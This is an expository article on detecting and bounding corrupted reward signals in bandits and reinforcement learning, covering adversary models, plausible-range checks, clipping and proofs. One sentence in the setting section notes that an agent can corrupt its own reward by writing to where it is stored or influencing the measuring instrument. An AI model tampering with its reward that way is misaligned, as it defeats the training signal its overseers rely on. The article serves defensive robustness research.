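# Detecting and bounding corrupted reward signals in reinforcement learning

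## Rewards, noise and corruption: the setting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. Nobody tells the program which action was right, so it shifts towards the actions that have earned high rewards. This works as long as the rewards are genuine, but in many applications some are false because a bot fakes clicks, a sensor fails or a logging job writes the wrong value. Statisticians have worked on averages of partly false data since the 1960s. The theory for learners that also choose which data to collect is much younger, and a good deal of it starts from the model set out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). This theory covers how much harm false rewards can do and how a learner can limit that harm without knowing which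 rewards are false.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. There are K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed reward distribution with an unknown mean μ(a), which by convention lies between 0 and 1. In round t the learner picks an arm a_t, receives one reward from that arm's distribution, and learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. In an example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the arms are possible headers for a web page and the rewards are clicks.

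Because the learner sees only the payoffs of the arms it picks, it has to spend some rounds on arms that may turn out to be bad. Regret measures the price. If μ_max is the mean of the best arm, then

R(T) = Σ_t (μ_max − μ(a_t)),

which is the definition that Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use. Take two arms with means 0.6 and 0.5. A learner that plays the worse one in 80 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 8. A learner that settles on the worse arm for good loses 0.1 in every round from then on, so its regret grows in proportion to T. That is what failure looks like in this field. Without corruption, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T when the arms differ clearly, and to about √(KT) in the worst case.

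### States and transitions

In a bandit, the learner's choices don't affect which arms are available next or how their rewards are distributed. A Markov decision process adds a state that changes as the learner acts. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies a version divided into episodes of H steps. At each step the learner observes a state s, chooses an action a, earns a reward with mean r(s,a), and moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and its value is the average total reward it earns in an episode.

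A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. Regret is defined the same way, with policies in place of arms, so each episode adds the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner used. But there can be far more policies than arms. With A actions and S states, there are A^S ways to assign one action to each state, which is more than a million for 4 actions and 10 states.

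Other work has no episodes and lets the process run forever, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) aims to protect Q-learning from corruption in this setting. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every state and action. Each entry estimates the discounted total reward from taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The algorithm updates an entry using the reward just observed and the table's estimate for the next state, so a false reward first affects one entry and then spreads to the entries of states that lead to it. Maity and Mitra measure success by the largest error of any entry in the final table, so their guarantees are not directly comparable with bounds on regret.

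Both of these papers also let an adversary interfere with the states or transitions. That is a separate problem, and checking the range of rewards does not help against it.

### The observed reward

The clean reward is the number that the environment generates: the true mean plus honest noise. The learner receives the observed reward, which may be a different number. For a bandit,

y_t = μ(a_t) + η_t + c_t,

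where η_t is noise with mean zero and c_t is the corruption, which is zero in every round that nobody and nothing interfered with. In a Markov decision process r(s_t, a_t) takes the place of μ(a_t). The same three-part sum appears in Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, with a mean that is a linear function of the action's features. The learner sees y_t alone. It cannot read off how much of a surprising value is noise and how much is corruption, and most of the difficulty comes from there.

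Some corruption is deliberate. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme describe bots that keep making searches to trigger a rival's ad and never click on it, so that the ad seems unpopular. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of large web services, where an intruder can change a reward when the system joins it to the action, or on its way to the module that updates the policy. Other corruption is accidental, as when sensors or logs fail, patients in a trial do not follow their prescriptions, or a beekeeper miscounts dead mites. An agent can also corrupt its own reward, if the reward is stored somewhere the agent can write to or if its actions affect the instrument that measures the reward. The equation represents all of these as a nonzero c_t. Faults that occur in the same state every time are a special case, because they leave the learner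 no uncorrupted sample from that state to compare with.

Regret is computed from the arms' true means, so corruption does harm only by steering the learner to worse arms. In the 2018 model, the learner earned the altered rewards, and regret was a sum over those. The choice hardly matters while corruption is small, because altering rewards by C in total changes the best arm's sum and the learner's sum by at most C each, so the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C. With unlimited corruption, it matters a lot. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, observe that a contaminated reward distribution may have no finite mean, and then there is nothing sensible to compare the learner with. The older convention has some merit when the disturbance is real. One of the 2018 examples is a restaurant with construction work next door, whose guests presumably do have a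 worse evening. For faked clicks and broken sensors, the true means are the right basis for regret.

### Two kinds of noise

How suspicious a large reward should look depends on what honest noise can do. Sub-Gaussian noise with scale σ has large deviations at most about as often as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

P(|η| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−x²/(2σ²)) for every x > 0.

Normal noise satisfies this, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays within a bounded interval, for a suitable σ. Heavy-tailed noise comes with a much weaker promise, a finite variance and nothing else:

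E[η²] ≤ σ².

From the variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality gives P(|η| ≥ x) ≤ σ²/x². At x = 10σ this bound is 1 in 100, while the sub-Gaussian bound is about 4 in 10^22. With only the variance bound, a learner may have to expect as many as 100 clean rewards that far from the mean over 10,000 rounds. If the noise is sub-Gaussian, a reward 10σ away from every possible value of the true mean is almost certainly corrupted, and the learner can compute a plausible range, an interval that clean rewards almost never leave. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the same reward may well be clean. Tani and Futami assume even less than a finite variance, only that the average of |η|^p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2.

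The beekeeper example, from Basu and colleagues, shows that the two problems can be hard to tell apart. The beekeeper compares treatments by the number of mites that fall dead. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution with mean 100, its standard deviation would be 10, but the published counts that Basu and colleagues cite have a standard deviation above 200. The true distribution may have heavy tails, or people may have miscounted, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

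### When the adversary moves

In this literature, an adversary is a worst-case model of whatever sets c_t. A guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds against a faulty sensor, provided the fault stays within the adversary's limits. Guarantees depend as much on what the adversary can see before it acts as on how much it can change.

In the 2018 model the adversary commits first. The learner chooses a probability for each arm, the environment generates a clean reward for every arm, the adversary looks at those rewards and alters any of them, and only then does the learner draw its arm. The adversary may know the learner's policy and the whole history, but not the draw. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite order, in which the learner pulls an arm, the arm generates a clean reward, and the adversary sees both before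 it decides what the learner will observe. Names for these adversaries differ between papers, so it is safer to describe them by what they see. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) calls the first weak and the second strong. Wang and colleagues call the first medium and the second strong, and use "weak" for an adversary that ignores the learner's play.

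The order matters because an adversary that sees each action may need far less corruption than one that commits beforehand. Suppose the adversary wants the learner to give up on the best arm. If it sees each action, it can wait until the learner pulls that arm and then push the reward below the mean of the second-best arm. The learner soon stops pulling the best arm often, so the adversary rarely has to act again. Wang and colleagues note that the total corruption may be as low as order log T, depending on the algorithm. An adversary that commits beforehand does not know when the learner will pull the best arm, so it has to lower that arm's reward in all T rounds, which takes total corruption of order T.

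Choosing arms at random gives a learner some protection against an adversary that commits to its corruption before seeing the action, but not against one that sees the action first. Many algorithms correct for uneven sampling by dividing an observed reward by the probability of pulling the arm that produced it. If the learner pulls an arm 1% of the time, each unit of corruption in a reward observed from that arm shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary that commits in advance has only a 1% chance of placing that unit in a round when the arm is pulled, so the expected shift is 1. Di and Gu point out that an adversary that sees the action can wait until the learner pulls the rare arm and corrupt the reward then.

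Accidental corruption is among the milder kinds. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) models random measurement errors as an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its false distributions in advance without knowing the outcomes or the rounds in which those distributions will be used. The strongest adversary in the paper knows every past and future clean outcome.

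### Measuring corruption: C, N and ε

The corruption budget adds up sizes:

C = Σ_t |c_t|.

This form applies to an adversary that sees the action, where only the chosen arm's reward can change. For an adversary that commits before seeing the action, the sum takes the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner pulled that arm. Wang and colleagues show that, when the learner knows the budget C, an adversary that sees the action can add regret of order KC, where K is the number of arms, while one that commits adds only regret of order C. With 50 arms, these differ by a factor of 50.

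The corrupted-round count N is the number of rounds with c_t ≠ 0, whatever the size of the change. Papers do not always distinguish N from C. Gupta and colleagues first define C as a number of rounds and then generalise it to a sum of sizes, and the 2019 paper on episodic learning uses C for the number of corrupted episodes, which is N here. If no single corruption exceeds 1, C is at most N and confusing the two is harmless.

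A third measure is the fraction ε of corrupted rounds. Its usual form is Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber: in each round, independently, the learner observes a clean reward with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary value with probability ε. If P is the distribution of clean rewards and H the distribution of the false values, the observed rewards follow

(1 − ε)P + εH, with ε < 1/2.

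H can produce arbitrarily large values. Basu and colleagues give each arm one fixed H, so the false values do not depend on the learner's past actions. Maity and Mitra let an adversary choose each false value based on the whole history, but the rounds it can corrupt are still selected at random.

Alternatively, the adversary also chooses which rounds to corrupt, up to a fixed share of them. This makes it stronger than random replacement with the same ε. With ε = 1% and T = 10,000, about 100 rounds are false in either case. Under random replacement, the chance that the first ten rounds are all false is 1 in 10^20. An adversary that chooses freely can corrupt the first 100 rounds, so the learner starts with no honest data. Gupta and colleagues describe an intermediate rule from Kapoor and colleagues, under which the share of false rounds may not exceed the limit at any point. With a 1% limit,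 the adversary cannot give a false reward before round 100.

### One huge corruption

N and ε do not measure the size of each corruption, which determines how far it moves an average. Suppose a learner has 100 samples of one arm, and corruption lowers one of them by 1,000,000. The arm's average falls by 1,000,000/100 = 10,000. True means lie between 0 and 1, so the arm now looks far worse than any arm could be, and a learner that ranks arms by their averages will not return to it. If corruption were limited to size 1, the average would move by at most 0.01, well below its standard error of 0.1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

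In both cases N is 1 and the corrupted share is 1%. Only C differs, at 1,000,000 versus 1. Collecting more data isn't a practical fix either, because the learner would need 100 million samples of that arm to reduce the shift to 0.01.

Guarantees in terms of C don't help either when C is this large. With means between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound that contains KC is uninformative once KC reaches T. For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, that happens at C = 10,000, and the single false reward above is a hundred times that. Several of the papers avoid the problem by assuming limits on the corruption. Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues require the altered rewards to stay in [0,1], and Di and Gu cap each |c_t| at 1. Such limits are natural for clicks, since a click counts as 0 or 1 no matter who made it. A number from a sensor or a log file has no such limit, so the learner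 has to impose one itself.

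## Computing the range of plausible rewards and flagging what falls outside

The learner knows the range of mean honest rewards and the scale of their noise. Before the first round, it uses these to compute the range of plausible rewards, and it then flags every observed reward outside that range as probable corruption.

### From a tail bound to an interval

The derivation starts from the tail bound for sub-Gaussian noise, applied to a single round and a threshold b:

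P(|η_t| > b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/(2σ²)).

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive the bound P(|η| > b) ≤ 2exp(−b²/(2σ²)) by assuming that the noise η satisfies E[exp(sη)] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2) for every number s. By Markov's inequality, P(η > b) ≤ exp(σ²s²/2 − sb) for every positive s. The right-hand side is smallest at s = b/σ², where it equals exp(−b²/(2σ²)). The lower tail has the same bound, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

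To get from one round to T rounds, the learner uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So

P(|η_t| > b in at least one round) ≤ 2T·exp(−b²/(2σ²)).

Now let δ be the risk of a false alarm that the learner is willing to accept over the whole run. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives exp(b²/(2σ²)) = 2T/δ, and therefore

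b = σ√(2 log(2T/δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every noise term lies between −b and b. The mean of whichever arm the learner pulled lies between 0 and 1, so every clean reward lies in [−b, 1+b]. That is the plausible range. If the means lie in some other interval [m, M], the range is [m − b, M + b].

For σ = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, 2T/δ is 2,000,000 and its logarithm is about 14.51. Then b = √29.02 ≈ 5.39, and the plausible range is [−5.39, 6.39]. The range widens only slightly in longer runs, with b reaching 6.18 for a million rounds and 7.21 for a billion.

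The union bound does not require independent rounds, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* points out for the maximum of any finite set of sub-Gaussian variables. This matters because a learner chooses its arms based on earlier rewards, some of which may be false. The argument only requires that the noise in each round satisfies the tail bound regardless of what happened before. The guarantee also holds against an adversary that sees the clean reward before acting, since the environment has already generated the noise. When the rounds are independent, the union bound is only slightly loose. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of a large deviation, the exact chance of at least one in 10,000 rounds is 0.00995, and the union bound gives 0.01.

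### One δ for the whole run

The main analysis in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) assumes that rewards stay in [0,1] even after corruption. A short remark covers sub-Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and unlimited corruption. In that case, the learner treats a reward outside [−c′ log(1/δ), 1 + c′ log(1/δ)], where c′ is an unspecified constant, as very probably corrupted and moves it back into that range.

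Their expression does not include T, because the tail bound behind it covers a single reward. A learner that checks 10,000 rewards must therefore apply a union bound, using δ/T in place of δ. If it instead applies the sub-Gaussian tail bound with δ = 0.01 to each round separately, it gets b = 3.26, which looks safe for any one reward. However, an arm with mean 1 and normal noise would produce about six false alarms in 10,000 rounds. With the union bound, the expected number is at most 0.01.

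The paper's expression also has log(1/δ) where the formula for b has a square root. With δ/T = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8, so c′ = 1 would give a range of [−13.8, 14.8]. This makes no difference in the paper, because its regret bounds are stated only up to logarithmic factors. But it matters for a learner that has to check rewards, because false values more than twice as large would fit into the wider range.

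### Episodes and unknown horizons

With episodes of H steps, T counts episodes and the learner receives HT rewards. The union bound runs over all of them:

b = σ√(2 log(2HT/δ)).

For 10,000 episodes of H = 20 steps, with σ and δ as before, b is 5.92. Wei and colleagues scale the rewards so that each step's reward is between 0 and 1/H and an episode's total is between 0 and 1. Dividing the rewards by H also divides σ and b by H, so the range for one step becomes roughly [−0.30, 0.35]. A learner that scaled the rewards but kept σ = 1 would compute a b 20 times too large.

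The check is much weaker for learners that see only the total reward of an episode. If the H noise terms are independent, their sum is sub-Gaussian with scale σ√H. The total of a 20-step episode then has a plausible range of about [−24.1, 44.1]. If the honest total is 10, a false reward at one step has to add more than 34 before the total leaves the range. A learner that checks each step's reward before adding them up would flag an addition of about 6.4 to an honest reward of 0.5.

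The formula for b also needs T, so a learner that may run indefinitely can't use one fixed b. *High-Dimensional Statistics* shows why for independent normal noise, where the probability that the first N values all stay below any given limit tends to zero as N grows. But with b = 5.39, an arm with mean 1 and normal noise of scale 1 takes about 28 million rounds on average to produce its first false alarm.

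The remedy is a range that widens with time. Give round t its own share of the risk,

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so these shares add up to δ however long the run lasts. The half-width in round t is then

b_t = σ√(2 log(2/δ_t)) = σ√(2 log(π²t²/(3δ))).

In the running example, b_t starts at 3.40, passes 5.39 at round 78 and reaches 6.96 at round 10,000. The check is therefore slightly stricter early on and looser later. Jun and colleagues spread their risk in the same proportion, 1/N², when they bound the error of an arm's average after N pulls. Other ways of spreading it work just as well. *Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (2022) gives inequalities for infinite sequences whose widths grow with log(i(i+1)), which corresponds to shares of δ/(t(t+1)). With those shares, b_t would be 6.89 at round 10,000.

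### How the noise class changes the range

The width of the range depends far more on the assumption about the noise than on T or δ. The table compares four assumptions, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| What the learner knows about the noise | Half-width b | b for T = 10,000 | b for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never exceeds B in size | B | B | B |
| It is sub-Gaussian with scale σ | σ√(2 log(2T/δ)) | 5.39 | 6.18 |
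| It has a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ | (σ/√2)·log(T/δ) | 9.77 | 13.0 |
| Its variance is at most σ² | σ√(T/δ) | 1,000 | 10,000 |

When noise is bounded, the range is exact and a reward outside it is certainly false. The learner doesn't need to choose δ or know T. A learner with bounded rewards should use the bounds directly instead of the sub-Gaussian formula. For example, a click pays 0 or 1, so any other number is an error. By Hoeffding's lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* proves, noise confined to an interval of length 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2. With this σ, the formula gives a range of [−2.69, 3.69], so a learner using it would accept a click worth 3.

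The Laplace distribution has two exponential tails, heavier than those of any sub-Gaussian distribution. The learner can still compute a usable range for it, but b now grows with log(T/δ) rather than its square root. The width in the remark by Wei and colleagues has the same form, so its apparent slack would also cover Laplace noise, with a suitable constant.

If only the variance is known, the range must come from Chebyshev's inequality. The union bound multiplies σ²/b² by T, and setting Tσ²/b² = δ gives b = σ√(T/δ). This range is so wide that the check can detect only absurd values. In the example, b is 1,000, so a false reward of −900 would pass as plausible. Among 100 samples of an arm, it would lower the average by about 9, although the true means differ by at most 1.

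A better proof could not make this range noticeably narrower. Consider noise that equals 1,000 on average once in a million rounds and about −0.001 the rest of the time. Its mean is zero and its variance is about 1, so it satisfies the assumption. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of seeing the value 1,000 at least once is about 1%. To keep false alarms below 1% for every distribution with variance 1, the learner therefore has to use a range that extends to about 1,000.

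In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) consider a filter that ignores every reward above a known bound. They reject it for reward distributions with infinite support, where uncorrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, and instead use cut-offs estimated from the data. Discarding large uncorrupted rewards can distort the learner's estimate of an arm's mean reward. If an arm gives a reward of 1,000 once in 2,000 pulls and 0 otherwise, its mean reward is 0.5, but a learner that ignores rewards above 100 will estimate it as 0.

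### What a flag shows

The probability that the learner flags any clean reward during the run is at most δ. This bound does not apply to the probability that a particular flagged reward is clean, which also depends on how common corruption is.

Suppose corruption strikes at random in a share ε of the rounds, and a corrupted reward falls outside the range with probability q. Let p be the probability that a clean reward falls outside. By Bayes' rule,

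P(corrupted | flagged) = εq / (εq + (1 − ε)p).

In the running example, p is at most δ/T, or one in a million. If 1% of rewards are false and half of these fall outside the range, a flagged reward is corrupted with probability above 99.9%. If only one reward in ten million is false, the same formula can give a probability as low as 5%. This second case rarely matters in practice, because a run of 10,000 rounds would then almost never contain any flags, correct or mistaken. As long as the noise assumption holds and corruption isn't extraordinarily rare, the learner can treat a flagged reward as corrupted.

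This calculation can't be done for an adversary that chooses which rounds to corrupt and what values to insert, because the adversary then decides ε and q. The bound on false alarms still holds, since it concerns only clean rewards. It is also rather conservative, because rewards from an arm with mean 1 can realistically leave the range only at the top, and normal tails are somewhat lighter than the sub-Gaussian bound. With normal noise of scale 1, the true chance of any false alarm in the example is at most about 4 in 10,000, compared with the bound of 1 in 100.

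### Corruption that raises no flag

A reward inside the range may still be false. Suppose an arm has mean 0.5 and normal noise with standard deviation 1, and a fault subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. With the range [−5.39, 6.39], the learner flags a reduction of 4 only 3% of the time, a reduction of 5.89 half the time, and a reduction of 8 about 98% of the time. It almost never flags a reduction of 2 in a single round, although that is twice the greatest possible difference between two arms' mean rewards. The learner would have to test running averages to find a fault of that size.

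An adversary that sees the clean reward can do more damage than a fixed reduction would. If it replaces every reward from this arm with −5.38, it lowers the arm's average by almost 6 without triggering a flag. It needs no inside information about the threshold, because anyone who knows σ, T and δ can compute b.

Accepting more false alarms narrows the range only slightly. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.5 allows a 50 times higher chance of a false alarm but only shrinks b from 5.39 to 4.60. Reducing noise helps more, because b is proportional to σ. With σ = 0.1, the range is [−0.54, 1.54]. If some arms are noisier than others, the learner should compute a separate b for each, since a single b has to be large enough for the noisiest arm and so misses more corruption on the quieter ones. Even with σ = 0.01, where the range is about [−0.05, 1.05], an adversary can still turn a 0 into a 1 without leaving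 the range.

### When σ is wrong

If the learner sets σ too high, the guarantee on false alarms still holds, but the learner misses more corruption. Setting σ too low is worse because false alarms increase quickly. Suppose the learner uses σ = 1 and the range [−5.39, 6.39], but the noise is normal with a true σ of 2. For an arm with mean 0.5, each end of the range is 5.89 from the mean, or 2.94 standard deviations. A normal variable falls further out than that with probability 0.00325, so the learner flags about 32 in 10,000 honest rewards, compared with an expected maximum of 0.01 in 10,000 if σ were 1.

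The expected number of false alarms grows rapidly with the error in σ, from about 0.9 when the true σ is 1.5 to about 500 when it is 3. The shape of the distribution also matters. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces about 2.4 false alarms in 10,000 rounds on the same arm, so a learner that knows the standard deviation can still violate its false-alarm guarantee if it is wrong about the tails.

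A wrong σ also changes the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 0.1% of the rewards are false and half of these fall outside the range. In 10,000 rounds the learner flags about 5 false rewards, and with a true σ of 2 it also flags 32 uncorrupted ones, so only 13% of its flags are correct. If 1% of the rewards are false, 61% of its flags are correct.

The flagged values give some indication of what went wrong. If the learner has only underestimated σ, uncorrupted rewards will fall slightly outside the range. With a true σ of 2, hardly any of the 32 would lie below −9.5 or above 10.5. Many flags just outside both ends are therefore a reason to recheck σ, though a careful adversary could produce the same pattern. A reward of 1,000,000 is harder to explain this way, because σ would have to be about 186,000 for that value to be plausible. Range checks are most reliable against extreme false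 rewards, which also distort an average the most.

### Where σ and the range of means come from

Much of the theory assumes that these numbers are known. Jun and colleagues take σ as known to both the learner and the attacker. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) notes that almost all work on K-armed bandits assumes either a specific family of distributions or sub-Gaussian rewards with a known σ. In an application, the best source for these numbers is the definition of the reward. A designer who decides that a sale is worth 1 and everything else 0 knows the range exactly. For a measured reward, the instrument's specifications or a supervised calibration run can provide σ.

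Estimating σ from the rewards themselves is risky because false rewards may already be in the sample and inflate the estimate. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and 1% of the sample consists of false rewards of 1,000,000. The sample standard deviation is then about 99,500, which gives b ≈ 536,000. The learner would still flag 1,000,000, but it would accept 500,000. If 4% of the sample is false, b rises to about 1.06 million and the learner accepts the false rewards too. The same happens whatever the size of the false rewards, because b grows in proportion to them.

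Corruption can also make the estimated standard deviation too small, for example if a sensor sticks at a typical value. But to halve the estimate, the fault would have to replace three quarters of the rewards with their mean. The range would then be [−2.69, 3.69], and the learner would flag about 14 in 10,000 honest rewards from an arm with mean 0.5 and normal noise.

Even with clean data, the standard deviation may be the wrong number to use. Noise that equals 10 once in 10,000 rounds and about −0.001 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but it satisfies the sub-Gaussian tail bound only if σ is at least 2.25. A learner that uses 0.1 gets a range of [−0.54, 1.54] and flags every one of the rare large rewards. Measures of spread based on the middle of the sample, such as the interquartile range, resist a few huge false values but have the same weakness. The formula for b concerns one-in-a-million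 events, and the learner can't infer anything about those from the middle of the distribution unless it already knows the shape of the tails.

The learner also can't reliably check its assumption about the tails by sampling clean rewards. Suppose it assumes that clean rewards fall outside the range once in a million rounds, but the true rate is once in 10,000. A clean sample of 10,000 rewards still has a 37% chance of containing none outside the range.

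Hadiji and Stoltz show that not knowing the range of rewards hurts a learner even when the rewards are bounded and uncorrupted. Such a learner can't achieve both of the usual orders of regret, √T in the worst case and log T on easy problems. If it keeps its worst-case regret at order √T, measured relative to the width of the range, its regret on easy problems must also be at least of order √T.

Hadiji and Stoltz's proof uses a rare, very large reward that is not corrupted. Suppose two arms have means 0.6 and 0.5, and the worse one is changed so that it gives a reward of 200.5 once in 1,000 pulls on average. Its mean rises to 0.7, making it the better arm. A learner that pulls it 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the large reward, in which case it cannot tell whether the arm has been changed. If it had estimated the plausible range from those 500 pulls, it would flag the first reward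 of 200.5 as corruption, even though that reward is what makes the arm worth choosing. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the upper end of the range. Hadiji and Stoltz cite earlier work by Honda and Takemura that achieves regret of order log T when only the lower end is unknown.

A learner that doesn't know the bound can use a number that keeps growing instead. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) does this for heavy-tailed rewards, replacing the missing bounds with a slowly growing function of time. The same method can also be tried on the sub-Gaussian range. If the learner uses log t in place of σ, its range becomes valid as soon as log t exceeds the true σ, which takes 8 rounds for σ = 2 and about 22,000 rounds for σ = 10. The learner never has to estimate anything from data that may be corrupted. But the range keeps widening even if the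 noise is small, and by round 10,000 the half-width b_t has reached about 64. The learner would then still flag a false reward of 1,000,000, but not one of 50.

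## Clipping, and the reduction from unbounded to bounded corruption

When a reward is flagged as probably false, the learner can clip it, replacing it with the nearest endpoint of the plausible range. With σ = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the range is [−5.39, 6.39], so a reward of 1,000,000 becomes 6.39, a reward of −40 becomes −5.39, and a reward of 2 stays the same. The learner then passes the clipped rewards to an algorithm that tolerates bounded corruption.

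Wei and colleagues sketch this reduction in one paragraph, without proving it or working out how much corruption remains. The proof takes only a few lines. The bounds below derive from their idea but do not appear in their paper, and they are sharper than what that paragraph claims.

### Proof of the reduction

Write x_t for the clean reward in round t, so that the observed reward is y_t = x_t + c_t, and let

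clip(y) = min(max(y, −b), 1 + b).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every clean reward in the run lies in the plausible range. In that case, clip(x_t) = x_t in every round, so clipping has no effect on rounds without corruption.

For the corrupted rounds, the proof uses the fact that clipping never moves two numbers further apart. If both lie inside the range, their distance stays the same. If one or both lie outside, the distance shrinks or stays the same. So

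|clip(y_t) − x_t| = |clip(y_t) − clip(x_t)| ≤ |y_t − x_t| = |c_t|.

Both clip(y_t) and x_t lie in an interval of length 1 + 2b, so they are also at most 1 + 2b apart. The corruption that remains in round t is therefore at most min(|c_t|, 1 + 2b), and adding up the rounds gives

Σ_t |clip(y_t) − x_t| ≤ Σ_t min(|c_t|, 1 + 2b) ≤ min(C, N(1 + 2b)).

In the running example, 1 + 2b is 11.77. If an adversary corrupts 50 rounds, the total corruption after clipping is at most 50 × 11.77 ≈ 589, whether it added 20 or 20 billion to each reward. For a single reward that is 1,000,000 too low, clipping reduces the shift in the average of 100 samples from 10,000 to at most 0.12.

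The middle expression is more useful than the last one when faults vary in size. Suppose a sensor reads 0.01 too high in 9,950 rounds and returns arbitrary values in the other 50. Then C has no limit and N is 10,000, so we only know that the last expression is below about 118,000, which exceeds the largest possible regret. The middle expression adds up the rounds individually and gives 9,950 × 0.01 + 589 ≈ 688.

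The figure of 589 is also pessimistic, because the adversary can shift a reward by the full 11.77 only when the clean reward is at one end of the range, which almost never happens. With normal noise around a mean of 0.5, moving each clean reward to the farther endpoint shifts it by 6.7 on average, or a total of 334 over 50 rounds.

If the adversary commits before the learner draws its arm, C also counts changes to arms that the learner did not pull. The clean rewards of all K arms then have to stay in the range, so the union bound covers KT noise terms instead of T. With ten arms, b rises to 5.80, and the corruption remaining after clipping is at most about 630 for 50 corrupted rounds. The bound increases by a similar amount when the learner doesn't know T and uses the slowly widening range. In that case, 50 corrupted rounds at the end of the run can leave up to 746.

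### The bias on honest rewards

Clipping also changes an honest reward in the rare case that it leaves the range, and this pulls the average slightly away from the true mean. The noise has to exceed b in size for this to happen, and clipping then moves the reward by at most |η| − b. The expected change per round is therefore at most

∫_b^∞ P(|η| > u) du ≤ ∫_b^∞ 2·exp(−u²/(2σ²)) du ≤ (2σ²/b)·exp(−b²/(2σ²)) = σ²δ/(bT).

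The second inequality comes from multiplying the integrand by u/b, which is at least 1 over the range of integration and makes the integral easy to evaluate. The final equality holds because b is chosen so that 2·exp(−b²/(2σ²)) = δ/T.

In the running example, the bias is at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per round, or 0.0019 summed over 10,000 rounds. For an arm with mean 1 and normal noise, the actual bias is about 30 times smaller than this bound. A learner trying to distinguish two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5 can ignore this bias.

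### When the adversary shifts the mean

In the model that Wei and colleagues use, the adversary replaces the true mean reward μ with another number μ_t before the environment adds zero-mean noise. A corrupted round therefore has no clean reward to compare with, so the paper measures corruption as the distance between the two means, |μ_t − μ|. The adversary chooses μ_t from what happened in earlier rounds and can't see the current round's noise.

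After clipping, the learner receives a reward with mean m_t = E[clip(μ_t + η_t)]. Let h be the mean it would receive without corruption, E[clip(μ + η_t)]. Since clipping never increases distances, m_t and h differ by at most |μ_t − μ|. By the bias bound, h and μ differ by at most σ²δ/(bT). And because m_t lies in [−b, 1+b] while μ lies in [0,1], m_t and μ can never be more than 1 + b apart. Summing over the run gives

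Σ_t |m_t − μ| ≤ min(C, N(1 + b)) + σ²δ/b,

where C is now the sum of the distances |μ_t − μ|. The same argument works for every arm or policy separately, so it also covers the paper's definition, which takes the largest shift over all policies.

With 50 corrupted rounds, the bound is 50 × 6.39 + 0.002, or about 319. This is little more than half of 589, because an adversary that can't see the noise can't pick out clean rewards at one end of the range and move them to the other. The bound also holds in every run, not just with probability 1 − δ. δ is no longer a probability of failure, but it still affects both terms. A smaller δ reduces the bias but raises b, which raises the cap of 1 + b per round.

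### What a cap is worth

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues needs a limit, c_max, on the corruption in any one round. It runs several copies of a base algorithm in parallel, each assuming a different total corruption, from 2, 4 and 8 up to the largest total that c_max allows. Each copy also gets an allowance of 21·c_max·log(T/δ) in case it is unlucky in which rounds it receives. With c_max = 1, the largest assumed total for 10,000 rounds is 2^14 and the allowance is about 290. Clipping to the plausible range gives c_max = 6.39, which raises the largest assumed total to 2^16 and the allowance to about 1,850. If the only known limit were c_max = 1,000,000, the allowance would be about 290 million, which is too large to be useful in a run of 10,000 rounds.

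Q-learning has no such parameter, but arbitrarily large false rewards can make it fail too. Maity and Mitra prove this in their 2024 paper with a small example. In one state, the true reward is always 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". With probability 1%, the adversary replaces these rewards with −999 and 999. The average reward becomes 0.99 − 9.99 = −9 for "left" and 9 for "right", so Q-learning settles on the wrong action, and both of its entries for this state are off by 10. Larger false rewards can make the error as large as the adversary likes. If the learner knows that true rewards lie in [−1, 1] and clips what it observes to that range, the averages are 0.98 and −0.98, so the error is 0.02 and "left" remains the better action.

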